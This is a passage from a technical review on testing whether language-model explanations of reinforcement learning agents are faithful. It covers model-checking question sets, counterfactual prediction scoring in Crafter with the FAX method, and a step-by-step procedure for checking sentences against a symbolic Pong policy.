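*Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model as a judge. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues) studies explanations of agents' failures with measures that include coherence and helpfulness, but a false explanation can score well on both.

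Automatic grading is safer when each question has a definite answer. In *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024), language models judged whether a proposed action was the one a MountainCar agent would take next. Grading by hand gave results close to those from an automatic comparison with the agent's real action. The manual review also showed that the models went wrong because of errors in logic, physics, arithmetic and their understanding of the task.

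### Grading against exact answers

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, avoid the need for a judge by asking questions that a program can answer exactly. Probabilistic model checking takes a complete mathematical description of an environment and calculates the best possible chance of reaching a goal from every state. They use ten types of question:

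- **One state:** how likely success is from there with the best play, and whether the state is a bottleneck that every successful run must pass through.
- **Actions:** which action is best, which is worst, and how all of them rank.
- **A group of states:** whether it contains a bottleneck, or a dead end from which success is impossible.
- **Two states:** which is more promising, which is safer, and which is the bottleneck.

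In one of their example questions, an agent at (1,3) on a 5 × 5 grid must reach an exit at (4,4) and avoid a trap at (2,3). The language model must rank the moves up, down, left and right. Suppose the first coordinate is horizontal, so the trap is immediately to the agent's right. Suppose also that a move works as intended 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time, and that there is no time limit.

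An agent beside the trap can always move directly away from it, and a sideways slip then cannot take it into the trap. From any safe square, the best play therefore reaches the exit eventually with probability 1. This gives the following values:

| Move | What can go wrong | Chance of reaching the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Nothing | 1.0 |
| Up or down | 10% chance of slipping into the trap | 0.9 |
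| Right | 80% chance of entering the trap | 0.2 |

The correct ranking is left, then up and down in either order, then right. Gross and Spieker illustrate the reply format with the ranking right, down, up, left, which would be the reverse of the correct order here. That ranking may look sensible because the exit is to the right.

They tested three open-weight models in seven environments, including a slippery grid, a river-crossing puzzle, job scheduling and dam control. The questions came from states chosen to be difficult. Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step, passed 85% of the tests, and Gemma 4 31B passed 70%. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, passed 43%, below the 51% expected from random answers. On randomly chosen states, it did about as well as guessing.

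Pass rates differed widely between environments. Qwen3.5 passed 99% of the tests on the river-crossing puzzle but only 59% on job scheduling, where random answers passed 53%. The river crossing is a famous puzzle, so the model may have learned about it in training. The 85% average is a poor guide for someone who needs explanations of a scheduling agent.

Gross and Spieker say a language model must pass these tests to give faithful explanations, because explanations are built from facts such as which states are dangerous. This is true of an explanation that calls a move safe or optimal. But a language model could correctly report that a tree tests for rubble even if it couldn't identify the best way to search a building.

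Passing is not enough, because the questions are about the best possible play, not what a particular agent does. An agent might go left out of habit, and a language model that knows left is the safest move could give a sensible but false reason for it. The language model's skill at the task could even make such explanations more convincing. The same approach could test claims about a fixed policy, since a model checker can analyse that policy in its environment, but these experiments did not do so.

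All three models are much newer than GPT-4 or Llama 2, but they have open weights, so the results may not carry over to proprietary models. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes in arithmetic and logic, but it would still need information about the agent to tell a Search agent from a Rescue agent in an ambiguous state.

### Predicting what a trained network does

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of trained policies directly. They gave three Crafter agents different rewards, so one looks for diamonds, one collects as many items as possible and one avoids attacking monsters. The 41 test questions, such as why an agent made a pickaxe and not a sword, are about particular states.

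A language model reads each explanation and makes five predictions, each giving a change to the situation and the action the agent will then take. A program makes the change, runs the agent's policy and checks whether the agent takes the predicted action. The score is the share of correct predictions. This kind of test relies on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict behaviour on related inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) states this principle in the context of language models explaining their own answers.

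Qwen3-32B wrote the explanations and made the predictions. The table also gives the explanations' fluency on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the explanation was made | Correct predictions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 20% | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 14% | 0.99 |
| Language model choosing its own tools | 18% | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools and a fixed procedure | 17% | 0.99 |
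| The same, then asked to reconsider its draft | 18% | 0.96 |
| FAX | 46% | 0.97 |

The tools made almost no difference until the system also tested the draft. FAX splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the policy. Suppose one claim is that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX treats the claim as refuted and removes or rewrites it. FAX leaves out claims it cannot settle or marks them as uncertain.

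When all versions started from identical drafts, FAX scored 22 percentage points higher than the version that only reconsidered its draft. Reconsidering made no measurable difference, so rewriting alone cannot explain the improvement. This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model needs to experiment on the agent to explain it. However, the tests raise average token use from 14,900 to 38,700 per question.

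The size of the improvement is less certain. FAX and the grader both change a state and run the policy, so the grader favours the kind of claim that FAX keeps. The predictions also depend on the explanation, so the test may be easier for a text with a few simple claims than for a more ambitious one. For the same reason, 46% is not the share of statements that are true. The study had no human participants, and it did not include a comparison system that used the same number of extra runs without aiming them at particular claims.

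FAX can also reject a true claim. Suppose a Pong agent moves down if either the ball or the opponent's paddle is low. When both are low, raising only the ball leaves the action unchanged, so the test would wrongly reject the claim that the agent responds to the ball. Changing each feature separately and then both together would show that either one being low is enough to make the agent move down.

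A language model can use prior knowledge to predict well without a faithful explanation. On three standard classification tasks, such as predicting diabetes, a language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX and 0.50 for chance. A model can also predict an agent's actions without identifying the reason for them. Given a sample of moves by the search-and-rescue agent on a fixed route, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly 65% of the time but named the strategy only 5% of the time. It predicted well because it had noticed that the agent moves north and south.

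*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness measures an open problem, since each measure relies on different assumptions and the conclusions can vary between tasks and models. For an agent in a simulator, prediction after a targeted change is the best of these methods, because the agent's policy provides the correct answer and nobody has to know its strategy in advance. Experts are still useful for noticing when a text leaves out an important pattern.

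### Checking a sentence by running the policy

Anyone who has the symbolic policy can check a language model's sentences about it. The check has four steps:

1. Rewrite the sentence as a condition on the inputs and a predicted action.
2. Choose the states to test, such as recorded play or random positions.
3. Run the policy in the states that meet the condition and count how often the prediction is right.
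4. If the sentence gives a reason, change only that feature and see whether the action changes.

The invented Pong rule moves the paddle down if the ball is more than 0.05 below it. Suppose a language model writes, "The paddle moves down when the ball is below it." Vertical positions run from 0 at the top of the screen to 1 at the bottom, so d, the ball's position minus the paddle's, is positive when the ball is below the paddle. This sentence therefore means that the action is "down" whenever d is greater than 0.

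If the heights of the ball and paddle are random and independent, the ball is below the paddle in about 5,000 of 10,000 states. It is more than 0.05 below in about 4,510 of them, so the sentence is true in about 90% of the states it covers. But in skilled play, the paddle stays close to the ball. If d is spread evenly between −0.10 and 0.10, the sentence is true in only half of the states where the ball is below the paddle. An accuracy score for a sentence therefore needs a description of the test states, as action agreement does.

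All the failures have d between 0 and 0.05, so the sentence can be corrected to "The paddle moves down when the ball is more than 0.05 below it", which is always true of the rule. When a policy is too complicated to check by reading, sampling states can put an upper bound on how often the description is wrong. If 1,000 independently sampled states produce no counterexample, the true failure rate in states sampled the same way is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the policy is a decision tree, a solver like the one used with VIPER could sometimes prove the claim for every state.

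Now suppose the sentence is "The paddle moves down because the ball is dropping fast." In recorded games, the paddle may often move down while the ball is dropping, so counting matches could make the sentence look correct. Step 4 shows that it is false. The rule does not use the ball's speed, so changing only the speed never changes the action.

A text can also be accurate but incomplete. The corrected sentence about moving down covers only 45% of the random states and leaves out when the paddle moves up or stays still. The check should therefore measure both the share of states for which the text predicts an action and how often that prediction is right. Rebuilding the whole policy from its description, as Bashir and colleagues did with game-playing programs, tests both at once.

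The first step is the hardest to automate. Words such as "near" and "usually" need numerical definitions, and a language model that does the rewriting may correct a vague or false sentence without flagging the change. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* describes a system that converts explanations into explicit rules, which people can inspect before they trust the score. Some sentences lose part of their meaning when converted. "The paddle is trying to intercept the ball" can become a prediction about where the paddle will be when the ball arrives, but a correct prediction would not show that the policy represents interception as a goal.

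If the rule is a surrogate for the network, the same tests have to be run on the network too. The explanation "The agent moves down because the ball is low" can be true of the rule but false of the agent if the network chooses its moves based on the opponent's paddle.
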